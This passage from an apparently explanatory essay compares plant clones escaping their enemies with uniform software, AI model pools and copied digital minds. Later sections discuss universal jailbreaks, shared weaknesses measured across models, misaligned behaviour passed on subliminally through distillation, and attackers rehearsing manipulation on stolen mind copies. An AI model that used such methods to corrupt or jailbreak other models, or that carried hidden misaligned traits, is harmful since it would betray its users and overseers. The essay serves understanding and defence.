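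Variety helps even when resistance is partial. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, among populations with the same average susceptibility, a uniform one has the largest epidemic. Suppose half the hosts in a mixed population are immune and the other half are twice as susceptible as the members of a clone. If R is 4 in both populations, the epidemic infects about 49% of the mixed population and 98% of the clone.

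That comparison makes some clones look worse than they are, because a clone's susceptibility may be well below average. The Italian rust could not infect forms B and C of skeleton weed, both of which were clones, and mixing either with form A would have added susceptible plants.

### How often a matched enemy arrives

If matched enemies establish themselves at a constant rate of h per year, a clone escapes them for T years with probability e^(−hT). With h = 0.005, or one every 200 years on average, the chance of escaping for a century is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one establishes itself.

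Records from New Zealand give a rough idea of realistic rates. Sikes, Bufford and colleagues (2018), in *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, estimated that 5.9 new species of fungal pathogen had established per year since 2000 on 131 introduced crop, pasture, fruit and forestry species. That is about 0.045 per host species per year, or one every 22 years. If h = 0.005, about one in nine of these would be a matched enemy capable of a serious epidemic. Nobody knows the true fraction, and the rate for a wild plant in another country could be very different.

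Suppose the population has five equally common types, and each faces its own independent risk of 0.005 a year. On average, matched enemies still reach 39% of the population within a century. But the chance that they reach all five types is 0.39⁵, or about 1%, while the chance that they reach at least one rises to 92%. Diversity therefore makes total loss very unlikely, although some loss becomes very likely. *A Note on Species Richness and the Variance of Epidemic Severity* (2019) describes a similar effect mathematically, in which more host species make the severity of epidemics less variable, and suggests that genetic diversity within a species could do the same.

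The rate h may also depend on how common a type is. If h is proportional to a type's share of the population, each of the five types faces a risk of 0.001 a year. Diversity then lowers the average loss as well as the risk of losing everything. The last row of this table adds an enemy that can infect all five types and accounts for half of each type's risk.

| Population and risk over 100 years | Expected share reached | Chance that enemies reach every type | Chance that they reach at least one |
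|---|---|---|---|
| One clone | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Five types, same h for each | 39% | 1% | 92% |
| Five types, h proportional to share | 10% | under 0.001% | 39% |
| Five types, half the risk shared | 39% | 22% | 78% |

The table covers only whether enemies arrive. If R were 4, an enemy that could infect only one of the five types would reach that type and then die out. The losses would occur only with enemies whose R was above 5, which could still spread when four-fifths of the plants were immune to them.

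### Does the risk grow as a clone spreads?

There is good evidence that widespread plants meet more enemies. Mitchell and colleagues found far more pathogens on introduced plants with large ranges than on those with small ones. In *Time and the Number of Herbivore Species*, Strong, McCoy and Rey (1977) compared the insects and other arthropods that attack sugarcane in 51 regions. They argued that the number of pest species depends much more on the area under cultivation than on how long the crop has been there.

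The pattern has exceptions. *Ecological disequilibrium drives insect pest and pathogen accumulation in non-native trees* describes pine, eucalyptus and acacia plantations in South Africa. The planted area of each group of trees predicted its number of foreign insect pests, but poorly predicted its number of pathogens and native insects.

These studies compare species or regions, so they don't show that a common genotype gains enemies faster than a rare one of the same species. The New Zealand mud snails are better evidence for that, because parasites there adapted to whichever clones had recently been common.

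We also don't know whether h stays constant over time. Strong and colleagues thought that the number of pests levels off, in which case most would arrive early and an old clone would face few new ones. Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of pathogens did not level off over 400 years. If pathogens accumulated from zero at a constant rate, plants that arrived 400 years ago would have ten times as many as plants that arrived 40 years ago. They actually had about six times as many, so a constant h is a tolerable first approximation for pathogens.

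### Enemies that can infect every type

Diversity cannot stop an enemy that infects all the types equally well, because no spores are lost on resistant plants. Garrett and Mundt give a formula for cases between immunity and equal susceptibility. If z is the susceptibility of the more resistant plants relative to the susceptible ones, the factor m in the earlier rule becomes m + (1 − m)z. When z = 0, the resistant plants are immune, and when z = 1, the factor is 1 and mixing has no effect.

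In the five-type example, the reproduction number becomes 4 × (0.2 + 0.8z), which exceeds 1 when z is greater than about 0.06. So an enemy that infected the other four types only a tenth as easily as its preferred one could still cause an epidemic, though a small one. This fits Paplauskas's finding that diversity clearly protected hosts only against specialists.

Generalist enemies may still do little harm to a fast-growing clone. *When the novelty wears off* presents a model of an introduced plant and a native plant that share an enemy but do not compete. The introduced plant grows faster and feeds a larger enemy population, which greatly reduces the native plant's abundance. Such a clone could become dominant without escaping its generalist enemies and without genetic variety.

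### Survivorship among clones

Suppose people introduced 1,000 clones 150 years ago, and each faced a high risk of meeting a matched enemy, h = 0.02 a year. About 50 would have escaped matched enemies for the whole period, since e^(−0.02 × 150) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Biologists would now study those 50 as examples of successful uniformity, while most of the others might have become scarce or vanished without anyone recording them.

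If all the clones faced the same constant risk, the survivors would be no safer than the rest had been, and enemies would reach about 63% of them in the next 50 years. But the risk probably differs between clones, in which case those at lower risk are more likely to survive. If half of the 1,000 clones had an annual risk of 0.02 and half had an annual risk of 0.002, about 25 of the first group and 370 of the second would escape for 150 years. An old clone is therefore probably one of the safer ones, but it is still a poor guide to how clones in general fare.

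We can also use a clone's record to put an upper limit on its risk. Siebold's knotweed reached Kew 176 years ago. If no matched enemy has established itself on British knotweed since then, the 95% upper bound on h is the value that would make such a long escape only 5% likely:

e^(−176h) = 0.05, so h ≈ 0.017

This is a weak limit. At h = 0.017, a matched enemy would have an 82% chance of arriving in the next century, but the record is also compatible with a risk close to zero.

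The bound is too low if we noticed knotweed partly because it survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) dealt with the same problem in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, which uses humanity's 200,000-year record to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Nobody could have studied that record if humans had died out early, so the paper tests several assumptions about how long it takes for a species that can study its own history to appear.

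If that happens at a random time, the bias is small. If the risk were high, the few survivors would mostly be young when they first examined their record, so a long record is still informative. For knotweed, their formula raises the bound from 0.017 to at most 0.027. If a fixed waiting time is necessary, however, every observer must have survived it, so only the years after it provide information about the risk.

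Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a fixed waiting time implausible for humanity, but it suits clones better, because a search for clones that have lasted a century excludes those that died out sooner. If knotweed had been noticed only because it had survived for 100 years, the remaining 76 years would give an upper bound of 0.039. With a minimum of 150 years, the bound would be 0.115, which is almost no limit. Knotweed is also famous for being a nuisance, so the right correction is probably smaller than either of these.

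### When a uniform population is safe

In this model, a uniform population can avoid a damaging epidemic in four ways.

**Matched enemies rarely arrive.** How rare they must be depends on how long the clone has to last. For a 95% chance of escaping for a century, h must be below about 0.0005, or fewer than one arrival every 2,000 years. At the New Zealand rate, fewer than one in 88 newly established pathogens would have to be a matched enemy.

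Quarantine can help keep pathogens out. Sikes and colleagues found that the rate at which new pathogens arrived in New Zealand rose with imports until about 1980, then levelled off even though imports kept growing. The rate fell for pathogens of crop and pasture plants, where biosecurity was strictest, and kept rising for those of forestry and fruit trees. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that biosecurity worked. Only about a third of the world's known pests and pathogens of New Zealand's crops were present there, so the country had not run out of new ones to import.

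**Enemies already present adapt slowly.** A matched enemy can arrive from abroad or evolve locally, so h is the sum of the two rates, and quarantine reduces only the first. If local parasites typically took a decade to adapt, as they did to common snail clones in New Zealand, h would be about 0.1 per year even if quarantine kept out every foreign enemy. The skeleton weed rust in Australia has adapted far more slowly, if at all.

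**The enemy transmits poorly.** If R is below 1 even in a pure stand, outbreaks die out however often the enemy arrives. Sparse plants may have this protection, as rubber trees do in the Amazon forest. Even when R is above 1, a single arrival can fail by chance. If the number of infections each host causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, one infected plant starts an epidemic 98% of the time when R is 4 and about 31% when R is 1.2. A successful clone can lose the protection of low transmission because its stands become denser, which makes it easier for an enemy to reach the next plant.

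**People respond faster than the enemy spreads.** While the outbreak is small, the average number of infected hosts in generation g is R^g. With R = 4, one infection leads to about 1,000 after five generations and a million after ten. A mixture of two types would take ten generations to reach 1,000, which gives growers twice as long to act. To stop the outbreak, growers would have to prevent more than three-quarters of new infections in the clone, compared with more than half in the mixture.

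A response cannot begin until someone notices the enemy. Sikes and colleagues estimated that, besides the 466 fungal pathogens already known on their 131 host species, about 55 more were present but undetected. In the example, the number of infected plants quadruples with every generation of delay.

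## Attacks on identical software and AI models

Copies of a computer program are more alike than the members of any plant clone, because they don't accumulate mutations. Attackers also search software for weaknesses on purpose, and one who finds a flaw in one copy can usually exploit it in every copy with the same version and settings. Software is therefore a good test of whether uniform populations are safe only while adapted attackers are absent.

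### The warning about a single operating system

In 2002, two biologists compared computer viruses with disease in a letter to the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. They thought the dominance of Microsoft Windows made data easier to share but also helped viruses spread, according to ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004).

The best-known warning came a year later, in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, by the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues. They argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, because a single flaw could expose most of the world's computers. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) added that farming monocultures need ever more energy and fertiliser. The software equivalent might be a constant supply of security patches.

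Bradner (2004) noted that if an organisation spread its computers evenly over ten operating systems that shared no code, a flaw in one system would threaten only about 10% of the computers. But Bradner thought it would be almost impossible to find more than three suitable systems, and called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, made a similar objection in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). South American farmers grow hundreds of kinds of potato, but a company can realistically run only two operating systems, and he considered two little better than one. In the previous section's model, splitting a population into two types helped more than Schneier's view would suggest, but did not prevent the epidemic.

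### When uniform software is easier to defend

Schneier also pointed out that expertise is scarce, so one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less skilled staff.

Software variety can make a network weaker. As the earlier model showed, dividing a population into several types can make it more likely that a matched enemy will reach at least one of them. Plants still benefit from the division, because a rust that infects one form of skeleton weed gains no ability to infect the others. In a network whose computers trust each other, however, an intruder who gets into one can often use it to reach the rest.

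The US Air Force had to weigh these arguments when it decided to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the plan in 2007. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divides attacks into three kinds:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone has set up a computer.
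- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself.
- Trust attacks exploit one computer's assumption that another is trustworthy.

Uniformity helps against configuration attacks, because experts can check a single setup carefully. It makes technology attacks worse, because one flaw exposes every machine. The workshop recommended going ahead with a uniform network because its members believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind, though they had no data to confirm this. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easier route was closed, so the network's safety would partly depend on how attackers responded.

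To prepare for that, the report recommended automated diversity, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program, such as where it stores data in memory, without changing what the program does. An attack that relies on those details will usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. But the technique works only with a certain probability, a crash can itself be serious in a military system, and researchers had already defeated some versions of the technique.

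Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that combining a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Plant clones have no good equivalent, since somatic mutations are not known to give their ramets usefully different defences.

### Why Macs had so few attackers

For years, criminals wrote a great deal of malware (harmful software) for Windows and very little for Apple's Macs. Many Mac owners believed that their computers were better protected. Macs may instead have been spared because attackers were focused on Windows, which would be the closest match in computing to enemy release.

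Few criminals were exploiting flaws in Macs, but there is good evidence that Macs were not especially hard to attack. Researchers broke into them at an annual hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011, according to TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011). Securelist, a site run by the antivirus company Kaspersky, notes that a 2007 project had already revealed many exploitable flaws.

O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when that would change. Let m be the share of computers that are Macs, and a the share of attacks that antivirus software blocks. The model assumes that every other computer runs antivirus software, that no Mac does, and that all computers are equally valuable to a criminal. Macs become the better target when

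m > (1 − a)(1 − m), which means m > (1 − a)/(2 − a)

If antivirus software on PCs blocks 80% of attacks, Macs become the better target once they make up more than 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of all computers. If it blocks none, the threshold is half. A rare system can therefore lose its protection without becoming more common, because the common system becomes harder to attack.

The prediction failed in April 2012, when a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) puts the Mac's share then at about 11%, well below the threshold. In a Forbes article that MacSurfer republished, O'Donnell explained that antivirus software had improved more than he had expected. With a detection rate of 93%, the threshold falls to 6.5%. But Macs had passed that level years before Flashback, so the corrected threshold predicted an outbreak too early.

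Estimates of the Mac's share also varied too much for a precise test. Securelist put it at just over 5% of computers worldwide in 2011, while TUAW cited 11.7% to 17.6% for several rich countries, based on website visits.

Treating the threshold as a switch also ignores competition for victims among criminals who attack the same computers. This competition should push some of them to Macs well before Macs become the better target overall. Suppose the attackers of each system divide its vulnerable computers equally. At an 11% share and 80% detection, the ratio of Mac attackers to Windows attackers would settle at 0.11/(0.2 × 0.89), or about 0.62, so 38% of attackers would target Macs. The actual proportion targeting Macs seems to have been far smaller, though few Macs ran software that would have reported an attack.

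The missing factor is probably the cost of switching, which O'Donnell acknowledged leaving out. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* explains that criminals could buy ready-made tools for Windows but had to build their own for Macs. In 2011 someone began selling a kit for making Mac malware, which Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* describes as the first of its kind. Flashback followed about a year later. The timing fits this explanation, although there is no sign that Flashback's makers used the kit.

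An attacker also doesn't have to give up Windows in order to attack Macs. If there are N computers in total, each successful attack is worth v, and it costs c to develop an attack on Macs, the extra work pays when

mNv > c

If the cost of an attack falls to a tenth, the share a system needs to be worth attacking also falls to a tenth. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that AI is making advanced attacks cheaper and available to more people. Many of these companies sell AI or security products, but if they are right, being uncommon will protect software much less than it used to.

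The Mac's history supports the idea that a vulnerable population can do well while attackers are absent. It also shows that human attackers can choose to adapt, which the psyllid from Kyushu could not do when it faced British winters. A criminal who sees millions of unprotected computers can decide to learn how to attack them.

### A weakness in shared cryptography

Most encrypted traffic on the internet relies on a few shared mathematical standards. Birman and Schneider warned in a workshop report that standards are a monoculture too, and that attackers would study them closely because so many people use them. Automated diversity does not help, because if the mathematics is weak, every correct implementation is weak.

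In December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms, disclose their methods or say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

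The algorithms had always had these weaknesses but seemed safe because nobody was known to have found them, just as English elm seemed safe before the more aggressive fungus arrived. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. That is reasonable, but the trust is justified only against the kinds of attacker that have tried. Even the record of survival is uncertain, because a spy agency that had found a weakness earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret.

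Unlike the elm's owners, the users of these algorithms have some warning. The companies told the US government before the public, and they say there is no immediate threat. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which use different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that US officials now consider the ability to replace an algorithm at least as important as its strength.

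This defence replaces one uniform standard with another before attackers can exploit the first, so it does not depend on variety. The same searchers will look for weaknesses in the new standards. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research does not provide a practical way to break either standard and is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run.

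Months earlier, researchers had used an AI model to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was fortunate because AI can test the new methods while the world is still adopting them. A standard that survives such tests has a more useful track record than one that only people have examined.

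Variety could still help if people used it in layers. If half of all messages use one encryption method and half use another, breaking either method exposes half the messages. But if every message uses both, an attacker who breaks only one can't read any of them. A plant population can't easily layer its defenses this way, because one plant's resistance does not protect another plant's tissues.

### Measuring shared weaknesses in AI models

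Many AI models from different companies have similar designs and learn from similar data, so they may be less varied than they look. Some developers also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a group of models shares the same weaknesses.

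An attack here is an altered input that makes a model fail, for example by misreading an image or answering a harmful request. Researchers usually report how often attacks succeed against a single model, or how often an attack on one model also works on another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead measure systemic adversarial robustness, k/M, where M is the number of models in a pool and k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool.

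Suppose a pool has ten models, and only four attacks are possible:

| Attack | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 |
| B | 5 to 8 |
| C | 9 |
| D | 10 |

Attack A alone compromises half the pool, so the pool's robustness at the 50% level is 1/10, or 0.1. Compromising 80% takes A and B, which gives 0.2, and compromising all ten models takes four attacks, which gives 0.4. If every attack worked on only one model, compromising the whole pool would take ten attacks and its robustness would be 1.

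An attack that works on one of ten identical copies works on all of them, so the score is 0.1 for every share of the pool. If no attack works, the score is defined as 1. Finding a single successful attack can therefore lower the measured robustness of a uniform pool from the highest possible value to the lowest. The score also ignores how hard an attack is to find, so ten copies that resisted experts for a year before failing would score the same 0.1 as ten that failed in a minute.

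In practice nobody can check every possible attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for an attack that compromises as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This can use more attacks than necessary, so the result is an upper limit on the true score, and the pool may be weaker than the result indicates.

They first tested the measure on three pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. In the least varied pool, the programs had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. The next pool also varied the training, and the most varied pool combined several designs. The most varied pool was substantially more robust than the other two when the researchers allowed only slight changes to the images, and it kept an advantage when they allowed larger changes. Random starting values alone evidently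 did not give the programs very different weaknesses.

### What happens when models learn from one teacher

The team then trained all 20 digit classifiers in the most varied pool on images labelled by a single larger program. Compromising 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer attacks. The success rate of attacks on individual programs barely changed, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the pool's increased vulnerability.

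The shared teacher may not be the whole explanation, because the 20 programs also trained on the same 240,000 images. Researchers could separate the two effects by training a matching pool on those images with labels from many different teachers.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used one pool of six language models, five of them from the same family, and another of eight models from five developers. They trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. (The paper gives the version as 4.6 in its main results but 4.5 in its introduction and appendix.) The table shows the average number of attacks needed per harmful request, over 100 requests.

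| Pool and stage | To compromise every model | To compromise half |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, original | 3.26 | 1.22 |
| Six models, after DeepSeek-R1 | 3.07 | 1.21 |
| Six models, after both teachers | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, original | 5.41 | 2.04 |
| Eight models, after DeepSeek-R1 | 4.07 | 1.49 |
| Eight models, after both teachers | 3.82 | 1.40 |

Training on shared teachers made both pools of models easier to attack as a group. DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on the pool of eight models, and Claude had the larger effect on the pool of six. The original pools were not very diverse either. About two attacks could compromise half of a pool from five developers, so counting developers would greatly overstate how many distinct targets an attacker faces.

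In a third pool of ten smaller language models, group robustness at the 85% level fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Some of the loss may therefore be a general weakening of the models' safeguards, which further training can cause regardless of the teacher. The larger fall in the group measure suggests that the models' weaknesses also became more alike. A comparison with pools given the same amount of training from varied teachers would be more convincing. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not apply to those.

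### Hidden traits and a shared base

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, but a student model trained on the rest still acquired it. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way.

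Cloud and colleagues saw this when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the base models were different. A shared base seems to work somewhat like close kinship between hosts, since something can pass between related models that does not affect unrelated ones. If vulnerabilities can also spread this way, a developer could create a family of models with the same hidden flaw without any suspicious text in the training data. However, the experiments concerned preferences and behaviour, and did not test whether the students shared the teacher's vulnerabilities.

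This mechanism also does not easily explain the results with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. The students in those pools came mostly from other model families, so they probably did not share a base with their teachers. They may have become more alike simply by learning the same visible habits of reasoning and answering.

### How long new models resist experts

Each release of an AI model exposes many identical copies to skilled attackers almost at once. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

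However, experts needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, up from about ten minutes in a model released six months earlier. The increase is roughly fortyfold, but it comes from one pair of models in one area, and attackers now have much more capable AI to help them.

Seven hours is still far shorter than the half-century that form A of skeleton weed spent in Australia before a matching rust arrived, though the comparison is not quite fair because the institute measures hours of expert work and the rust did not search deliberately. Because attackers do search deliberately, a constant yearly risk like h in the earlier model describes attacks on AI models poorly. The risk depends on how many people are trying, how skilled they are and how much they stand to gain, all of which are likely to increase as an AI model becomes more popular.

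Developers can also respond much faster than farmers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change every copy as soon as it learns of an attack, so uniformity speeds up repair as well as damage. The company cannot change copies that people have downloaded, which stay vulnerable until each owner replaces them.

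## Whether copied minds would lack adapted attackers

A copied mind is a digital mind that runs as many identical copies. Language models already run this way, whether or not they count as minds in any deeper sense. Nobody has yet built the other main candidate, a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. A trick that works on one copy should work on the others, so a large population of copies looks very vulnerable. But if nobody has learned how to exploit the mind, the copies might spread as safely as knotweed did in Britain.

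An adapted attacker here is a person or another AI that knows how to deceive, corrupt or take over a particular mind.

### Clans and superorganisms

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of copies in unusual detail. He assumes that people can copy emulations ("ems") cheaply, and uses standard economics to work out what would follow. All the copies of one original person form a clan. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and each could have billions or even trillions of members, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. New copies start with the same memories and habits, then diverge as their experiences differ. Most exist only for a short task.

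Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group would save a trusted member's state, copy it, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its values could drift. Copies of one saved state could staff an entire army or police force.

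Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on a single version would reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Competition might therefore preserve some variety, apart from any security benefit. But specialists copied from one person would probably still share many of that person's weaknesses, much as knotweed stems in sun and shade share a genotype.

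### Theft and shared weaknesses

Hanson and Shulman both emphasise the danger of theft. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) warned that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves. Emulations might therefore avoid travelling as data and prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in. Shulman expects the incentives for piracy to be far greater than for any software today, but does not discuss whether one attack could work on every copy.

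Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that exact copies could allow experiments to find psychological vulnerabilities and perfect attacks, which someone could then use on "an entire copy clan". They also think cyberattacks might tend to exploit weaknesses shared by many targets, so that rare but very damaging events could account for much of the expected harm. They make both points briefly, in a long list they put forward "very tentatively", and do not estimate how likely such attacks are.

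Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time from thieves, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also think that publishing the technology openly would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous otherwise. These conclusions are about the computers that run the minds, so they would matter even if every mind were different.

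Peter Eckersley addressed uniformity more directly in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015). He thought it was an open question whether a uniform approach to security is more vulnerable than a varied one. A uniform system can be very hard to break into if people invest heavily in defending it, but a successful break-in compromises everything.

None of these arguments relies on enemy release. Comparing copied minds to introduced clones is an inference, and so is applying the arguments about emulations to current language models.

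### Would a new mind leave its enemies behind?

No biological virus or bacterium could infect an emulation, but it would still have a human psychology, and swindlers have had thousands of years to refine flattery, blackmail and false urgency. In ecological terms, these are the methods of generalists. An emulation might at first escape specialists, the people who have studied how to deceive that particular person.

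Even that escape could be incomplete, because a former colleague or spouse of the original may already know what works on the copies. Hanson expects emulations to be about as elite as today's heads of state and billionaires, and such people leave long public records for an attacker to study.

A new language model is probably already partly familiar to attackers, because it often resembles earlier models in design and training data. Measured attacks on pools of models suggest that such similarities can produce shared weaknesses. Attackers can therefore try their existing methods on a new model on the day it is released. Eckersley also raised the possibility that AIs used for security could be vulnerable to an equivalent of social engineering, in which an attacker gets into a secure system by manipulating the people who run it.

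A mind with a very different design would be a better candidate for enemy release, because fewer existing attack methods should work on it. That protection would last only until attackers found new methods, and unlike knotweed's specialist enemies in Asia, they would be searching deliberately.

### Secrecy and rehearsal

Attackers need something to practise on. If a developer keeps a language model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret, outsiders can only send the model messages and study its replies. Anyone who has the weights can also inspect the model's internal values. Eckersley described a similar distinction between fuzzers, tools that generate large numbers of test inputs. "Black box" fuzzers use only a system's responses, while "white box" fuzzers also use its internal values to find the worst cases. Defenders built these tools, but attackers could use them too.

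With an emulation, a stolen copy would give an attacker an advantage that no swindler has ever had over a living person. A failed trick puts a person on guard, but an attacker can restart a copy from a saved state in which it remembers nothing. If each new approach has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n approaches works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, a swindler who gets one attempt will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who makes 30,000 attempts on a copy has about a 95% chance of finding something that works. The attacker can then use it on copies that control money or machinery.

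Shulman describes a benign version of this procedure. Trainers could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones that performed best and delete the rest. Some of the teaching methods found this way might work only on that mind. An attacker could run the same experiment to search for effective lies, and a lie that exploits one mind's quirks would be the equivalent of an enemy matched to one clone.

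Defenders can rehearse too, and they can start earlier. Shulman suggests testing copies exhaustively in staged situations before trusting them. This would help, but the testing may have to be very thorough. Suppose defenders find and repair 90% of a mind's weaknesses, and attackers then choose ten at random from the original set. The chance that defenders have repaired all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The defenders' odds are better if both sides tend to find the same easy weaknesses first, and worse if attackers think of kinds of attack that the defenders never considered.

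An attack that works on a saved copy might fail on one that has since learned from experience. Attackers could respond by rehearsing on copies with many different histories. Shulman's proposal to keep replacing workers with fresh copies would make their task easier, because a fresh copy might be identical to the one they had practised on. Replacement would remove a copy that an attacker had corrupted, but the new copy would have the same weakness and no memory of the attack.

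Hanson offers another possible defence. His emulations sometimes agree to enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so when something unusual happens they suspect a test and behave especially loyally. This might defeat crude attacks. However, a stolen copy would have the same suspicions, so an attacker could practise on it until an approach no longer made it suspicious.

Keeping copies out of attackers' hands is therefore very valuable, but a single failure can end the protection permanently. Bostrom and Shulman note that a state's wealth might consist largely of the intellectual property in its digital minds, and that the state could lose it through one act of piracy. Eckersley doubted that existing hardware could be made truly secure. Devices leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions, and many contain small processors whose designs date from the 1980s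 and 1990s.

For current language models, the same reasoning suggests that secrecy can slow attackers only if the developer has not published the weights. Anyone who downloads a published model can practise attacks on it without limit.

### Keeping copies apart

A mind on a disconnected computer cannot receive a hostile message. Shulman imagines teams of copies that inspect rival powers for treaty violations and can send only short, public messages, so that they cannot easily leak secrets in code. Similar limits on incoming messages could also give attackers less room to manipulate the copies.

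An isolated mind can do little useful work because it communicates with nobody. Healey (2026) recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that an investment bank cut off its internet access for a week in January 2003 while it fixed the flaw that the SQL Slammer worm was exploiting. A bank could tolerate a week offline, but Hanson expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, so a week would feel like 19 years to them.

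Isolating only a few copies would be easier. Eckersley recommended keeping spare versions of critical systems disconnected from any network. The spare copies of a mind would have the same weakness as the others, but defenders could use them to study an attack and prepare a repair before reconnecting them. The same approach could work for language models, although this is an inference from ordinary computer security.

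### Repairing every copy at once

A rust has to grow on one plant before its spores can reach the next, which gives growers some time to respond. But an attacker may be able to send the same message to every copy of a mind at once. The attack then doesn't have to spread from copy to copy, so the reproduction number in the earlier model matters little.

Using an attack everywhere also reveals it. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes a panelist who said criminals rush to exploit each cheap new flaw and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. Attackers with a rare and valuable method have reason to use it sparingly, since defenders may fix the flaw once they notice it. A population of copies could therefore suffer small, hidden losses for a long time instead of a sudden epidemic.

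Once defenders understand an attack, the same repair works on every copy, as it does with present language models. But repair is slower when many organisations run their own copies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most companies are less well equipped than defenders are usually assumed to be, because they depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. If they ran copied minds in the same way, many copies would stay vulnerable long after a repair became available.

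Emulations may be harder to repair than language models. Hanson assumes that brains will still be poorly understood and that engineers will be able to make only a few useful changes. If so, they might be unable to remove a psychological weakness directly. A clan could still teach one member to recognise a trick that exploits the weakness, then make its future copies from that member. This might work about as well as warning someone about fraud, which often leaves them vulnerable to a slightly different story.

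Existing copies would also need the warning. Hanson suggests that clans could coach their members through voices in their heads, using what they know about how similar copies have fared. Such a system could spread a warning quickly, but an attacker who took control of it could reach the whole clan through a channel its members trusted. Software update systems carry a similar risk.

Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a mind could review later changes to it and veto harmful ones. This would help against an attack that gradually changed the mind's loyalties, but it would help less if the attacker could exploit the same weakness to persuade the earlier state to approve the changes.

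### How the prize and the defences grow

A larger population of copies is a more valuable target. Shulman thinks the incentives for piracy would be exceptional because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does now. Bostrom and Shulman add that killing a human population destroys a country's production, whereas hacking or replacing a digital one can leave the hardware intact and transfer production to the attacker, which is unlike anything a plant pathogen gains.

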